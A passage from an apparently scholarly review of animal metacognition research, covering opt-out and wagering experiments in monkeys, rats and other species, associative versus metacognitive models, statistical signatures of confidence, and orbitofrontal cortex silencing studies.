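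One objection is that Hampton's monkeys had only 100 trials with the full set of delays, too few to learn separate payoffs for each. Jozefowiez and colleagues reply that the monkeys had already trained extensively with two delays and could have generalized from that training. They add that one of the two monkeys was no more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones, which suggests it was responding only to the length of the delay. They explain the pigeons' failure in the same way. Pigeons decline more tests after long delays without becoming more accurate on the tests they take, as expected if the delay influences them more than the memory does. This weakens the argument that pigeons, as good associative learners, should have passed if associative learning were enough.

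### What a good fit can prove

Smith later became critical of how researchers used these models. In *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015) fitted two models, each with two adjustable parameters, to about 3,000 trials of the density task by a macaque called Murph. The response-strength model's predicted response rates were off by an average of 1.9 percentage points. The average error was 1.4 points for the two-criterion model, which they treated as metacognitive.

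They then fitted the two-criterion model to the predictions of the response-strength model, and the two differed by an average of only 0.13 percentage points. They also simulated 17 animals, ranging from one that never declined to one that declined over more than half the scale. The wider the region between the two criteria, the higher the constant strength of the opt-out response had to be. A single smooth curve related the two quantities almost perfectly, so the models are effectively equivalent.

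Smith and colleagues conclude that neither model should influence the debate. They say that only the associative model has done so, and that reviewers have recommended rejecting papers because of the modeling results. They are right that a good fit can't show that Murph learned by association. But the 2008 simulation only had to show that an animal could pass both criteria without a separate monitor. To show this, the model has to pass both criteria, whether or not any real animal works the same way.

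Appeals to simplicity don't settle the matter either. Jozefowiez and colleagues write that Occam's razor "almost compels" the conclusion that animals lack metacognition. Smith and colleagues answer that people and monkeys produce nearly identical results in some of these tasks, so it would be simpler to explain both the same way. They also complain that their opponents propose a new cue whenever an experiment rules out the last one, whereas a single uncertainty signal would explain success in many tasks. The modelers had already used the similarity between people and animals to argue the opposite, that if reward learning explains the animals' results, it may explain the people's too.

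### Paying an animal to decline

The response-strength model works only if the opt-out response is attractive in itself, and food is an obvious way to make it so. Hampton's monkeys got food for declining, as did Foote and Crystal's rats. Suda-King gave orangutans two grapes for a correct answer and one for declining, and Inman and Shettleworth gave pigeons a small amount of grain for declining. Kornell, Son and Terrace rewarded monkeys for every opt-out because the animals were reluctant to opt out. In all these studies, an animal might decline hard trials because it detects its own uncertainty, or because food has made declining mildly attractive on every trial and no other response is stronger on the hard ones. The dolphin and the first monkeys in the density task got an indirect reward, an easy next trial.

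In 2006, Beran and his colleagues tried to remove the reward for declining altogether. Their monkeys judged whether a screen showed more or fewer dots than a certain number. A correct answer earned one pellet, and an error led to a 20-second time-out. Declining brought up the next trial, with no food and no guarantee that the new trial would be easy.

Crystal and Foote argue that declining still benefited the monkeys because it saved time. They simulated the task with different strengths for the opt-out response and found that food per minute was highest at an intermediate strength. For example, suppose each trial takes 5 seconds, half the trials are easy (90% correct) and half are guesses (50% correct). If the monkey answers one trial of each kind, it earns an average of 1.4 pellets in 22 seconds, including 12 seconds of time-outs, or 3.8 pellets a minute. If it declines the guess, it earns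 an average of 0.9 pellets in 12 seconds, or 4.5 a minute. Crystal and Foote also point out that these monkeys had previously earned food for moving the joystick down, the same movement they used to decline.

In *Reinforcement and Metacognition* (2009), Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti say that removing the reward is the wrong aim. In their example, a quiz-show host offers $1,000 for naming which of two teams won a soccer championship. A wrong answer has no penalty and leads to the next question, as does "don't know". A contestant who knows she has no idea should still guess. Even an animal with perfect knowledge of its own mind would need some benefit from declining, so any account of the task will involve reward. They think the information the animal uses when it chooses is what matters.

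A reward for declining is evidence neither for nor against metacognition, because metacognition and reward learning both predict that a rewarded animal will decline hard trials. Giving no food for declining removes one reason to decline, but declining will still have some value as long as errors waste time.

### Capuchins and the "middle" response

Researchers can also test the models by giving animals a different way to respond to the same difficult stimuli. In 2009, Beran, Smith and colleagues did this with six capuchin monkeys and two versions of the density task, in *The Psychological Organization of "Uncertainty" Responses and "Middle" Responses*. In one version, the monkeys could decline boxes of middling density. In the other, they could classify the same boxes as "middle" for a reward. The monkeys used the "middle" response but hardly ever declined. When the researchers equalized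 the overall pace and reward structure of the two tasks in a second experiment, five of the six monkeys behaved as before, and one also used the opt-out response appropriately.

The capuchins could clearly recognize boxes of medium density and learn a response to them. If opting out were just a third habit attached to the middle of the scale, they should have learned it about as easily as the "middle" response. The result is therefore good evidence against treating the two responses as the same, as the three-category explanation of the rat experiment does. It is weaker evidence against the response-strength model, which doesn't attach declining to the middle of the scale. In that model, a capuchin never declines because declining attracts it too little, though the second experiment makes it harder to explain why the attraction is so weak.

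Capuchins might also be more willing than rhesus monkeys to guess blindly between two answers. Beran, Perdue and Smith tested this in *What are my chances* (2014) by having monkeys find the largest of six shapes, so that a blind guess would usually fail. All the rhesus monkeys, including some that had never used an opt-out response before, selectively declined the hardest trials. Most of the capuchins declined some trials, but less often than the rhesus monkeys.

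In an experiment published in 2016, capuchins declined trials more often when they had six choices than when they had two. The researchers concluded that the species may differ in their tolerance for risk rather than in their access to their own uncertainty.

This makes the 2009 result weaker evidence against the reward-learning models. Suppose declining is worth 0.3 to a capuchin. A blind guess is worth 0.5 with two choices and 0.17 with six, so an animal that compares learned payoffs will decline only when there are six. But some evidence does not fit this simple account. In the 2016 experiment, the rate of reward did not seem to explain the pattern. Capuchins also rarely decline in two-choice tasks even when errors bring very long time-outs, which should make guessing less attractive.

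Writing about monkeys and pigeons, Jozefowiez and colleagues make a general argument that if one species passes a test and another fails, this shows only that the two use different information, not that the successful species has metacognition. This is a fair reply to the species comparison, but they still have to explain what information the rhesus monkeys use.

### Whether a learned value can be a form of monitoring

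In these models, an animal responds to its own internal percept. Crystal and Foote argue that this is not enough for metacognition. They distinguish a *primary representation*, such as an impression of a box or the trace of a picture, from a *secondary representation*, which is about a primary one. They point out that all representations are internal, so if responding to one were enough, choosing the correct picture in a memory test would also count as metacognition.

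Other researchers set a less demanding standard for metacognition. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* describes *procedural metacognition*, in which an animal controls its thinking through simple rules, such as looking for more information when something is hard to remember. The animal does not have to represent the rule, but it must be responding to an internal cue. An animal could learn such a rule through reward. The process would then be associative because of how the animal learned it, and it would still count as monitoring because the cue carries information about the animal's own thinking.

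The behavioral economic model comes closer to monitoring than its authors suggest. In its equations, the payoff of an answer is the probability that it is correct multiplied by the value of the reward. If an impression of 1.6 makes "dense" correct three times in four, the stored payoff for answering "dense" is three-quarters of the full reward. Dividing that payoff by the reward gives the probability that the answer is correct, which is how researchers usually define an animal's confidence. The model therefore contains a quantity that tracks the chance of error, even though no separate part of it examines the percept and represents it as uncertain. It lacks metacognition in Crystal and Foote's sense, but may have it in the procedural sense.

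Unlike a more general uncertainty signal, stored payoffs are limited by being tied to the percepts with which they were learned. Jozefowiez and colleagues say that their model can explain why an animal starts declining in a new task if the new stimuli resemble the old ones. They concede that it may have difficulty explaining how monkeys that learned to make confidence judgments about what they saw could then use them in a new memory task.

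## Experiments that withhold feedback or change the task

An animal that declines by looking up stored payoffs must at some point have been rewarded or penalized for responding to something like the present trial. Experimenters have tried to remove that support by delaying the feedback, by switching to a new task, or by asking for a judgment when the usual cues are missing. Interpreting the results requires a list of what the animal might be responding to, and Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), gives one with four entries:

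- *Environmental cues* are anything outside the animal that marks a trial as hard, such as the pitch of a tone, the length of a delay or a distracting noise in the room. An experimenter can test for them by changing the stimuli and seeing whether the animal still declines sensibly straight away.
- *Behavioral cues* come from the animal's own hesitation. Monkeys often look back and forth between pictures before choosing, and they tend to be slower when they are about to make a mistake. If they have to choose before the test appears, the test can't yet have made them hesitate.
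- *Response competition* arises when an animal can answer or decline at the same moment, so that declining wins whenever the urge to answer is weak.
- *Introspection* means that the animal responds to its own uncertainty or to the weakness of its memory. Hampton includes very simple forms, such as an internal flag that indicates that a memory is present but nothing about its content.

Hampton calls the first three mechanisms public and introspection private. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to search your memory, which nobody else can do. If a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, your friend can judge this about as well as you can.

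A 1998 experiment by Smith and his co-workers ruled out one of these explanations but not the others. Monkeys saw four random polygons in turn, then a single polygon, and had to indicate whether it had been in the list. Like people, they remembered the first and last items better than the middle ones, and they declined more tests on the middle ones. The experimenters assigned 101 polygons to the four positions at random, so nothing visible at the test marked an item as hard. But the options to answer and to decline were available at the same time, so hesitation and response competition remain possible explanations.

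One of the monkeys, Baker, also declined many tests on polygons that had not been in the list, although he was quite accurate on them. Hampton suggests checking whether Baker was slow on these tests. If he was, he may have been declining when he noticed a delay in his own response, whether or not he was likely to be wrong.

The table gives Hampton's verdicts on how well each experiment excludes the public explanations.

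| Experiment | Environmental cues | Behavioral cues | Response competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, tones (1995) | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys, density task (1997) | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys, list memory (1998) | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys, memory test chosen in advance (2001) | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |
| Apes and monkeys, looking into tubes (2001, 2004) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
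| Rats, length of a noise (2007) | Possible | Unlikely | Ruled out |
| Monkeys, bets on their answers (2007) | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |

His own 2001 experiment does best. The monkeys got new pictures every day, so they could not have learned which pictures to avoid. He still considers that a monkey might have used a behavioral cue, noticing from its posture or level of arousal whether it was attentive and taking the test only when it was. But the monkeys also declined the test when there had been no picture, and to explain that, one would have to assume that seeing a picture triggers the attentive state.

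Hampton tentatively concludes that introspection most likely controls the animal's behavior in that experiment. He reaches this conclusion by ruling out the other explanations on a list, so it depends on the list being complete, and he says the list probably isn't. For example, it omits the first-order explanation that the animal weighs the risk of a time-out.

### Feedback at the end of a block

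The procedures on Hampton's list remove cues, but an experimenter can also interfere with the learning that gives a cue its influence. In *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals in the comparative study of uncertainty*, Smith, Redford and colleagues (2006) did this by withholding feedback until the subject had finished a block of four trials, then delivering the block's rewards and time-outs in a rearranged order.

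Suppose a monkey answers four trials and gets one wrong. It then receives three pellets and one time-out, and any of the four answers could have caused the time-out. If it gets two wrong, there are six possible pairs of errors. With ordinary feedback, it would have learned after each answer whether that answer was right.

When feedback was deferred, the people and one of the two monkeys still declined trials adaptively. The researchers concluded that these responses were independent of feedback and of reinforcement history within the task. In their later critique of formal models, Smith and colleagues explain that the delay should matter to an associative learner because it blocks the normal route for learning habits. In that route, immediate feedback may allow the brain to adjust its connections from visual to motor cortex, perhaps with the help of cells in the caudate nucleus, a structure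 deep in the brain.

The result is good evidence against a habit built up trial by trial during the task, at least for the monkey that succeeded. It doesn't exclude all learning from rewards, because a learner could still credit each response with the total for its block. Over many blocks the other three trials would average out, so blocks in which the learner answered a hard trial would have somewhat lower totals than blocks in which it declined one. If the four outcomes are independent and equally variable, the total has four times the variance of a single outcome, so the learner would need about four times as many trials to estimate the value of answering with the same precision.

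Learning from deferred feedback is slow but not impossible for animals that complete thousands of trials. Whether monkeys can do it needs to be tested, and it would help to know whether they start declining trials adaptively as soon as feedback is deferred or only after many blocks.

### New tasks with deferred feedback

The monkeys could also have brought habits from earlier tasks. In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* (2010), Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues therefore gave people and monkeys a series of different kinds of opt-out tasks, to remove many of the cues that could carry a habit from one task to the next. They also deferred and rearranged the feedback. Both species still declined the hardest trials.

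A monkey that relies on stored payoffs can start each new task already knowing that one response lets it escape a trial, but it still has to learn which trials to escape. A general uncertainty signal would let it identify those trials immediately.

Couchman and colleagues suggested that the monkeys might monitor their decisions through a higher-level process that need not involve full self-awareness or consciousness.

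*Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) adaptively monitor uncertainty* describes another test for a general signal. The researchers mixed four kinds of task at random from trial to trial, and four of five macaques still declined adaptively. This counts against the explanation that a monkey gradually settles into a strategy while working on one task. It is weaker evidence against stored payoffs, because an animal with a separate set of payoffs for each task only needs to recognize which task it is facing. The study is therefore stronger evidence that monkeys can decline flexibly than that they use a single signal to do it.

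### Le Pelley's reinforcement-learning model

Couchman and colleagues argued that their results ruled out low-level associative learning. Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals*, replied that a simple associative model could reproduce the key findings, along with several others that researchers had used against such models. He says that the monkeys experienced the *most difficult* trials only under deferred feedback, so they may have learned from easier ones, which could explain how an associative model reproduces the results.

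According to Smith and colleagues, the model keeps a record for each combination of stimulus and response, and updates it over trials so that it reflects past rewards. A basic learner of this kind works as follows:

1. It stores a value, V, for each response to each stimulus, starting at 0.
2. It usually makes the response with the highest value, and occasionally tries another.
3. When feedback follows at once, it moves the value part of the way towards the outcome, R, using the rule V ← V + α(R − V), where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2 and a reward of 1 each time, V rises from 0 to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49.
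4. When it meets a new stimulus, it estimates the value of each response from the stimuli most like it.

The last step, generalization, lets the learner handle trials on which it has never had immediate feedback. For example, in the density task with the boundary at 30, the learner first gets immediate feedback on easy boxes, with densities of 10 and 50. A correct answer is worth 1, a time-out −3, and declining 0. After enough trials, "sparse" has a value of 1 at density 10 and −3 at density 50, and "dense" has the reverse.

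Now the researchers introduce the boxes in between, with deferred feedback. Suppose the learner ignores the summaries and takes an average of the two values it knows, giving more weight to the nearer one. For a box of density x between 10 and 50, the value of each answer is

V(sparse) = (20 − x) / 10

V(dense) = (x − 40) / 10.

At density 15, "sparse" is worth 0.5, so the learner answers. At density 30, both answers are worth −1, so it declines. The average of a good outcome and a bad one is negative here because time-outs are so heavily penalized. The learner declines every box with a density between 20 and 40, although it has never had feedback for any of them.

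The same method works in a new task if the learner first gets immediate feedback on that task's easy trials. It has to learn new values for the two answers, but declining can keep its old value because its consequence hasn't changed. Someone looking only at the difficult trials would see a monkey declining appropriately in an unfamiliar task without useful feedback.

The associative explanation works only if the animal had informative feedback on easier trials and extended what it learned to the harder ones along the dimension that makes them hard. It also requires declining to have a fairly stable value. Couchman and colleagues' argument, by contrast, requires that learning on the easier trials could not have prepared the monkeys to decline the hardest. It also requires that the monkeys could not learn much from the summaries.

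The two accounts make different predictions in principle. In the example, the learner declines boxes between 20 and 40 because they fall in the gap between the boxes it learned about, and it would do so even if it could see the difference between densities of 25 and 35 almost every time. An animal that monitors its uncertainty should decline only where it confuses the two categories. Suppose researchers gave one group immediate feedback on densities of 5 and 55, and another group immediate feedback on 20 and 40. The simple learner should decline over a wider range in the first group than in the second, while monkeys with equally good eyesight that rely on uncertainty should not. Other associative models could generalize in other ways, so a negative result would rule out only this version.

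### The exchange of 2014

Two years later the *Journal of Comparative Psychology* published an article by Smith, Couchman and Beran criticizing the associative models, together with commentaries and a reply. In one of the commentaries, Basile and Hampton (2014) summarize Smith and colleagues' argument that the associative accounts fail because, among other things, they don't describe performance in every kind of task and don't explain differences between species.

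Le Pelley also wrote a commentary. Smith, Couchman and Beran (2014), replying in *A Tale of Two Comparative Psychologies*, identify its crux as his definition of associative learning, which involves a state, a response and an outcome. In the learner described above, the state is an impression of density. But such a definition doesn't obviously rule out an internal state, such as a weak memory or a close contest between two answers. If the state can be internal, an animal that learns to decline when it detects its own uncertainty is also learning by association.

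Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "associative" means. Under Le Pelley's broad definition, no experiment in which the animal could have learned from the outcomes of its responses can refute an associative explanation. But we also learn little about whether a monkey monitors itself by showing that its behavior is associative in this sense. The remaining factual question is whether the state is tied to one sort of stimulus or tracks the likelihood of error more generally.

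Basile and Hampton propose a middle position. They agree with much of the criticism of the associative models but doubt that Smith and colleagues' alternative helps specify the mechanism. They would treat metacognition as a discrimination problem and study it with the methods of psychophysics, which measures how responses depend on stimuli. A researcher would vary one possible cue at a time to find out which one the animal is using.

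*A tale of two comparative psychologies* claims that the exchange revealed a "strong consensus" on the need to look beyond associationism. Carruthers, for one, supported the criticism of associative explanations. *Knowing Ourselves Together*, a 2020 paper on the cultural origins of human metacognition, however, considers simple associative mechanisms a plausible explanation of what animals do. One such mechanism is model-free reinforcement learning, in which an animal learns which actions are rewarded without learning how the world works. The paper adds that even if an animal's brain performs a second computation on top of its first decision, that computation might be automatic and learned in the same way.

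### Bets that transfer from perception to memory

A monkey can answer a test and then bet on its answer, rather than decline the test. Kornell, Son and Terrace used this method in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (working paper 2006, journal article 2007) with monkeys that had already learned to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks.

In the memory task, a monkey saw a series of pictures, followed by nine pictures at once, and had to touch the one it had seen before. Two icons then appeared. One was a high-risk bet, which won three tokens if the answer was correct and lost three if it was wrong. The other always won one token. The monkey could exchange its tokens for food, and it got no feedback before it bet. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the high-risk bet is better on average when

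3p − 3(1 − p) > 1,

which means when p is above two-thirds. A monkey that had guessed among the nine pictures would lose an average of about 2.3 tokens by choosing it.

The monkeys chose the high-risk bet more often after correct answers than after errors, and they carried this skill over from perceptual tests to a memory test. They bet after answering, so the bet did not compete with the answer. Any associations they had learned between payoffs and the perceptual stimuli would also have helped little when the task was to remember pictures. This is one of the hardest results involving a change of task to explain by associations with particular stimuli.

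The transfer of betting between perception and memory tasks is easier to explain by associations with the monkeys' own behavior. The monkeys took longer to give wrong answers, and also answers on which they then bet low. Hampton points out that a rule such as "bet low after a slow answer" would work equally well in both kinds of task, so the transfer cannot exclude this explanation.

Later experiments have addressed this objection. In *Metacognition in monkeys during an oculomotor task*, two monkeys responded to brief visual stimuli by moving their eyes and then bet on whether they had been right. Neither the visual cues nor their reaction times explained the bets, and the researchers concluded that the monkeys seemed to rely on internal traces of their decisions. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*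 found that monkeys' wagers depended on reaction time only when the researchers disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex. Kornell and colleagues tested different monkeys, which may have used speed as a cue, but these results show that monkeys can judge their answers without it.

In a second experiment, Kornell and colleagues found that monkeys could learn to request hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error. They took this as evidence that monkeys seek knowledge when they need it. Asking for a hint and betting low are quite different actions, so one learned habit is unlikely to explain both, though a monkey could have learned each separately.

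### Declining while remembering something else

If declining is an automatic habit, a monkey should be able to do it while attending to something else. Smith and his co-workers tested this with four macaques in *Executive attentional uncertainty responses by rhesus macaques* (2013). The monkeys classified boxes as sparse or dense. In one version of the task they could also decline, and in another they could classify medium-density boxes as "middle". The researchers sometimes gave them a memory task to do at the same time.

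The extra task disrupted declining far more than it disrupted any other response. The comparison with "middle" is the most informative, because if declining were just a learned reaction to boxes of medium density, the task should have disrupted it no more than it disrupted "middle". The researchers infer that declining depends especially on attention and on working memory, which holds information in mind for immediate use.

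The response-strength model also gives no obvious reason for a memory task to affect the opt-out response most. It could explain the result if a busy monkey loses interest in whichever response brings the least reward. If "middle" earned food here, as it did in the capuchin experiment, the opt-out and "middle" responses differed in reward as well as in how much thought they required.

Even if the result is accepted, it doesn't show that the monkeys represented their own uncertainty. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers argues that Smith and colleagues often conflate two meanings of "metacognition". One covers any process under executive control, the deliberate direction of thought and action, and the other covers only processes that represent mental states. A monkey that imagines what each response will lead to, and picks the one that feels best, would also need working memory,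 so the memory task would interfere with that just as it would with introspection. The experiment therefore helps to separate declining from habit, but either introspection or imagining outcomes could still explain it.

### An illusion of confidence

In most of these experiments, a monkey's confidence follows its accuracy, as nearly every theory predicts. Ferrigno, Kornell and Cantlon (2017), in *A metacognitive illusion in monkeys*, looked for a case in which it does not. People often judge how well they will remember something by how easily they can see or read it, even when this makes no difference to their memory. To test whether monkeys do the same, the researchers varied how easy the pictures in a memory test were to see and had the monkeys bet on their own accuracy before or after the test.

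The monkeys' bets depended on how easy the pictures were to see, even when their accuracy did not. This is hard to explain if the monkeys simply bet according to expected reward or the strength of their memories. Suppose a monkey is right on 75% of tests with clear pictures and 75% of tests with faint ones. With the stakes that Kornell and colleagues used, a high-risk bet earns an average of 1.5 tokens in both cases, so the monkey has no reward-based reason to bet differently. If its confidence came directly from the strength of its memory, it should also bet the same on both, assuming that equal accuracy reflects equally strong memories.

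The researchers propose that monkeys infer their confidence from cues that are usually reliable. A picture that is easy to see is often easy to remember, so clarity is a sensible cue, though it misleads in this experiment. Reward learning may still have a role, because a monkey could have learned over years of testing that clear pictures go with success. But the illusion shows that the monkeys' bets had not fully adjusted to the payoffs of the present task.

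It also complicates Hampton's division between public and private information. The clarity of a picture is public, since anyone looking at the screen can judge it, but the ease with which the monkey takes in the picture is private. We cannot tell from the bets alone which of these the monkey uses. *A similar basis for judging confidence in monkeys and humans* (Ferrigno, Bueno and Cantlon, 2019) points out that people don't always have direct access to the memories they are judging either, and sometimes rely on similar shortcuts. If relying on cues ruled out metacognition in monkeys, it would also rule out much of human metacognition.

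Monkeys probably use different information depending on when they choose whether to take a memory test. Hampton (2019) notes that having this choice improves their accuracy more when they can already see the test than when they have to choose in advance. Before the test appears, they may have little information except whether a memory is present. Once they see the pictures, they can also consider how hard the test looks. An advance choice is therefore the better way to find out whether a monkey can monitor its memory, but it may underestimate how well the monkey judges its chances when it can see the test.

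## Brain signals that separate confidence from choice

A monkey's bets show that it has some information about its chances of being right, but they don't show where in the brain that information comes from. Neuroscientists have looked for the source by recording from neurons while animals make decisions, and by disrupting parts of the brain to see which abilities suffer.

Researchers in these experiments look for a *dissociation*, in which an intervention changes an animal's confidence behavior but not its accuracy. Suppose a rat answers 80% of questions correctly, and bets high on 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its errors. After researchers silence part of its brain, it still answers 80% correctly, but now bets high on 78% of both correct answers and errors. It makes as many high bets as before, but they no longer separate correct answers from errors. The silenced area must have contributed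 something to the bets that it did not contribute to the answers, which suggests that confidence and choice depend on partly separate brain mechanisms.

Other results would be harder to interpret. If the rat bet high less often after both correct answers and errors, it might only have become more cautious. If its accuracy fell too, the silencing might have degraded the evidence that both choice and confidence depend on. Even a clean dissociation between confidence and choice doesn't show that the silenced area computes confidence, because the area might receive a confidence signal from another area and turn it into an action.

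### Waiting for water as a bet

In 2008, Adam Kepecs and his co-workers recorded neurons in rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps predict the outcomes of actions. The rats judged which of two odors was stronger in a mixture. Many neurons fired as standard models of decision-making predict for confidence. The rats could also stop waiting for a reward and start a new trial, but that choice showed only whether they stayed or left.

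Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, used waiting time as a finer measure of confidence. Ten rats smelled mixtures of two odors and went to a port on the left or right, depending on which odor was stronger. The mixtures ranged from easy (80:20) to impossible (50:50), in random order. A correct choice brought a drop of water after an unpredictable delay of 0.5 to 8 seconds. A wrong choice brought neither water nor any signal that it was wrong, so the rat had to decide when to give up. The researchers also withheld the water after 10 to 15% of correct choices to measure how long the rats would wait when they were right.

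Waiting is a bet because a rat that waits at the wrong port loses time it could have spent on another trial. Let C be the rat's confidence when it reaches the port, meaning the probability that it chose correctly. The delays roughly follow an exponential distribution with time constant τ, so a correct choice has still not paid off after t seconds with probability e^(−t/τ). If no water has come by then, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the rat is at the correct port:

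C e^(−t/τ) / (1 − C + C e^(−t/τ)).

In the experiment τ was 1.5 seconds. After three seconds without water, a rat that started out 90% confident should be only 55% confident, and one that started at 60% should be down to 17%. Dividing this probability by τ gives the rate at which the rat can expect water from moment to moment. It should leave when that rate falls below κ, the average rate of reward it could get by moving on. The best waiting time is therefore

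t = τ ln[ C / (1 − C) × (1 − κτ) / (κτ) ].

If moving on brings one reward every 7.5 seconds, a rat should wait about 2.1 seconds when it is 50% confident, 2.7 seconds at 60% and 5.4 seconds at 90%. In each case it leaves when its probability of being right has fallen to 20%, which takes longer if it starts out more confident.

Lak and colleagues estimated each rat's sensory noise from its choices, then adjusted κ until the model matched the overall spread of its waiting times. The model also predicted the relation between waiting and accuracy well, though they had not fitted it to that relation. On mixtures of intermediate difficulty, all ten rats were more accurate on the trials where they waited longest than on other trials with the same mixture. Across all trials, accuracy rose from chance after the shortest waits to nearly perfect after the longest.

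The researchers prefer this method to an opt-out task, in which each trial yields an answer or an opt-out, never both. An animal might opt out because its attention or motivation drops, without monitoring its uncertainty about the answer. A waiting rat has already answered, so each wait can be matched to a particular choice. The waits reflected more than confidence, though, because in seven of the ten rats they also depended on whether the previous trial had gone well.

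### The signature of confidence

Waiting times also showed a pattern that neuroscientists use to recognize confidence. Rats waited longer on easier mixtures when they had chosen correctly, but waited less on easier mixtures when they had chosen wrongly. The second result can seem strange at first, because one might expect an animal to feel surer about an easy question even when it gets it wrong.

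Signal detection theory explains the pattern using only a noisy impression and a criterion. Let m be the strength of the evidence, measured as the stimulus's distance from the boundary between the two categories, in standard deviations of the noise. The animal's impression, x, comes from a bell curve centered on m. The animal chooses "left" whenever x is above 0, which is correct if m is positive. The distance of x from 0 serves as its confidence.

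The animal is correct when x lands above 0, and its average distance from the boundary on those trials is

m + φ(m) / Φ(m)

where φ(m) is the height of the standard bell curve at m and Φ(m) is the share of the curve below m. It is wrong when x lands below 0, and the average distance is then

φ(m) / Φ(−m) − m.

The table gives the results for four strengths of evidence.

| Strength of evidence (m) | Accuracy | Average distance when correct | Average distance when wrong |
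|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

When the evidence is strong, the animal makes an error only if noise pushes its impression across the boundary, and noise that large rarely pushes it much further. On easy trials, the impression behind an error is therefore nearly always close to the boundary. When the evidence is weak, noise can easily push the impression well onto the wrong side, which makes the animal confident in a wrong choice.

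In *A mathematical framework for statistical decision confidence*, Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs proved that the pattern holds even if the noise doesn't follow a bell curve. They define confidence as the probability that a choice is correct given the animal's impression. They assume that the same impression always produces the same confidence, however difficult the trial, and that as the evidence gets stronger, high-confidence impressions become steadily more common among correct choices and steadily rarer among errors. The proof doesn't apply if the animal knows how difficult the trial is, as it might if the experimenter presented all the hard trials together. Lak and colleagues avoided this problem by mixing trials of different difficulty at random.

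Hangya and colleagues also proved that when the stimulus favors neither answer (m = 0), average confidence should be exactly 75%, even though the animal is right only half the time. This follows from the bell curve too. If an impression leads the animal to believe that "left" is correct with probability Φ(x), then at m = 0 that probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The animal picks the more probable side, so its confidence is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% and 100%, and averages 75%. The animal is overconfident on these trials because it can't distinguish them from trials with evidence for one side, but its confidence can still match its accuracy over all trials combined.

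The signature rules out some simple explanations. A rat that went only by the difficulty of the mixture would wait longer at 80:20 than at 56:44 whether or not it had chosen correctly. But a rat could show the signature by learning how often each impression of an odor had led to water, as in the behavioral economic model of opting out, because the stored payoffs in that model rise with distance from the boundary, as confidence does. The rat would need only the impression and the learned payoffs, neither of which is a representation of its own mind.

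Recent work on AI supports the same point, using systems that researchers can inspect directly. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, gave language models that accept images simple visual tasks, such as judging which of two patches had more contrast. They took the difference between the logits of the two answers as a possible confidence signal. Such a model produces identical logits every time it receives the same image, so the researchers added noise by making many images of equal difficulty that differed in irrelevant details, such as the exact position of the shapes.

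In the contrast task, the gap between one model's logits grew by 8.08 for each unit of evidence when the model was correct and shrank by 1.11 when it was wrong. This signature also appeared in two other perceptual tasks and a memory task, and in the three other models tested. It disappeared in more complex visual reasoning, although the gap still helped predict which answers were correct. The simple tasks show that the signal that selects an answer can produce the signature without a second signal that evaluates the answer.

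Finding the signature in a brain area is therefore good evidence that the area's activity tracks the probability of being correct, but not that the area monitors a decision made elsewhere. Xue (2024) adds that none of the proposed signatures is enough to show that confidence is such a probability, and that some don't always appear in real data.

### Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex

Recording from neurons can't show whether an animal uses their activity. To test this, Lak and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, through fine tubes implanted in the brains of nine trained rats. On alternate days, the rats received salt water or no injection.

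When the researchers examined the brains afterwards, they found that only four of the rats had all their tubes in the intended part of the orbitofrontal cortex. With this area silenced, these four judged odors as accurately as before. They also waited about as long on average, although one rat's average changed. But their waiting times were a much poorer guide to whether they had chosen correctly. They left earlier than usual after correct choices and stayed longer after wrong ones.

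Impatience or a loss of interest in water alone could not explain these opposite changes, because either would have shortened the rats' waits after errors too. The rats had not lost their sense of time either, or their average wait would probably have changed.

The five rats with misplaced tubes served as a comparison. In three, the tubes lay too far to the side, and the drug affected neither odor judgments nor the pattern of waiting. In the other two, tubes also lay close to the piriform cortex, which processes smells, and the rats became less accurate. The effect on confidence therefore depended on where the drug went. The group of four rats was small, but the confidence measure fell significantly in every one.

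Despite this result, the rats may still have had a good confidence signal elsewhere in the brain but been unable to use it to set their waiting time. The orbitofrontal cortex is known to influence waiting itself. According to *Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting*, activating its neurons during a delay improves an animal's ability to wait, and damaging or silencing it impairs control of waiting. Lak and colleagues think the area is more likely to receive a confidence signal than to compute one, but they leave the question open.

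An experiment with mice is consistent with the orbitofrontal cortex helping to adjust behavior to the quality of information. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity*, Marmur, Rajabi and colleagues (2026) had mice listen for a change in a sound. The sounds stayed the same throughout, but in some blocks of trials they predicted reward less reliably, and the mice then waited longer before responding. When the researchers silenced the orbitofrontal cortex, the mice adjusted their timing less. The mice were responding to the reliability of a sound and had no earlier answer of their own to judge, so the area may also contribute to timing in such cases. However, silencing it also led the mice to make more responses that appeared random, so the effect was less specific than in Lak's rats.

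### Monkey neurons that carry both

Recordings from monkeys suggest a closer connection between confidence and choice. In 2009, Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen published an experiment in which macaques watched a cloud of moving dots and judged which way most of them were going. The monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. On some trials, they could opt out by looking at a third target, which gave a smaller but certain reward.

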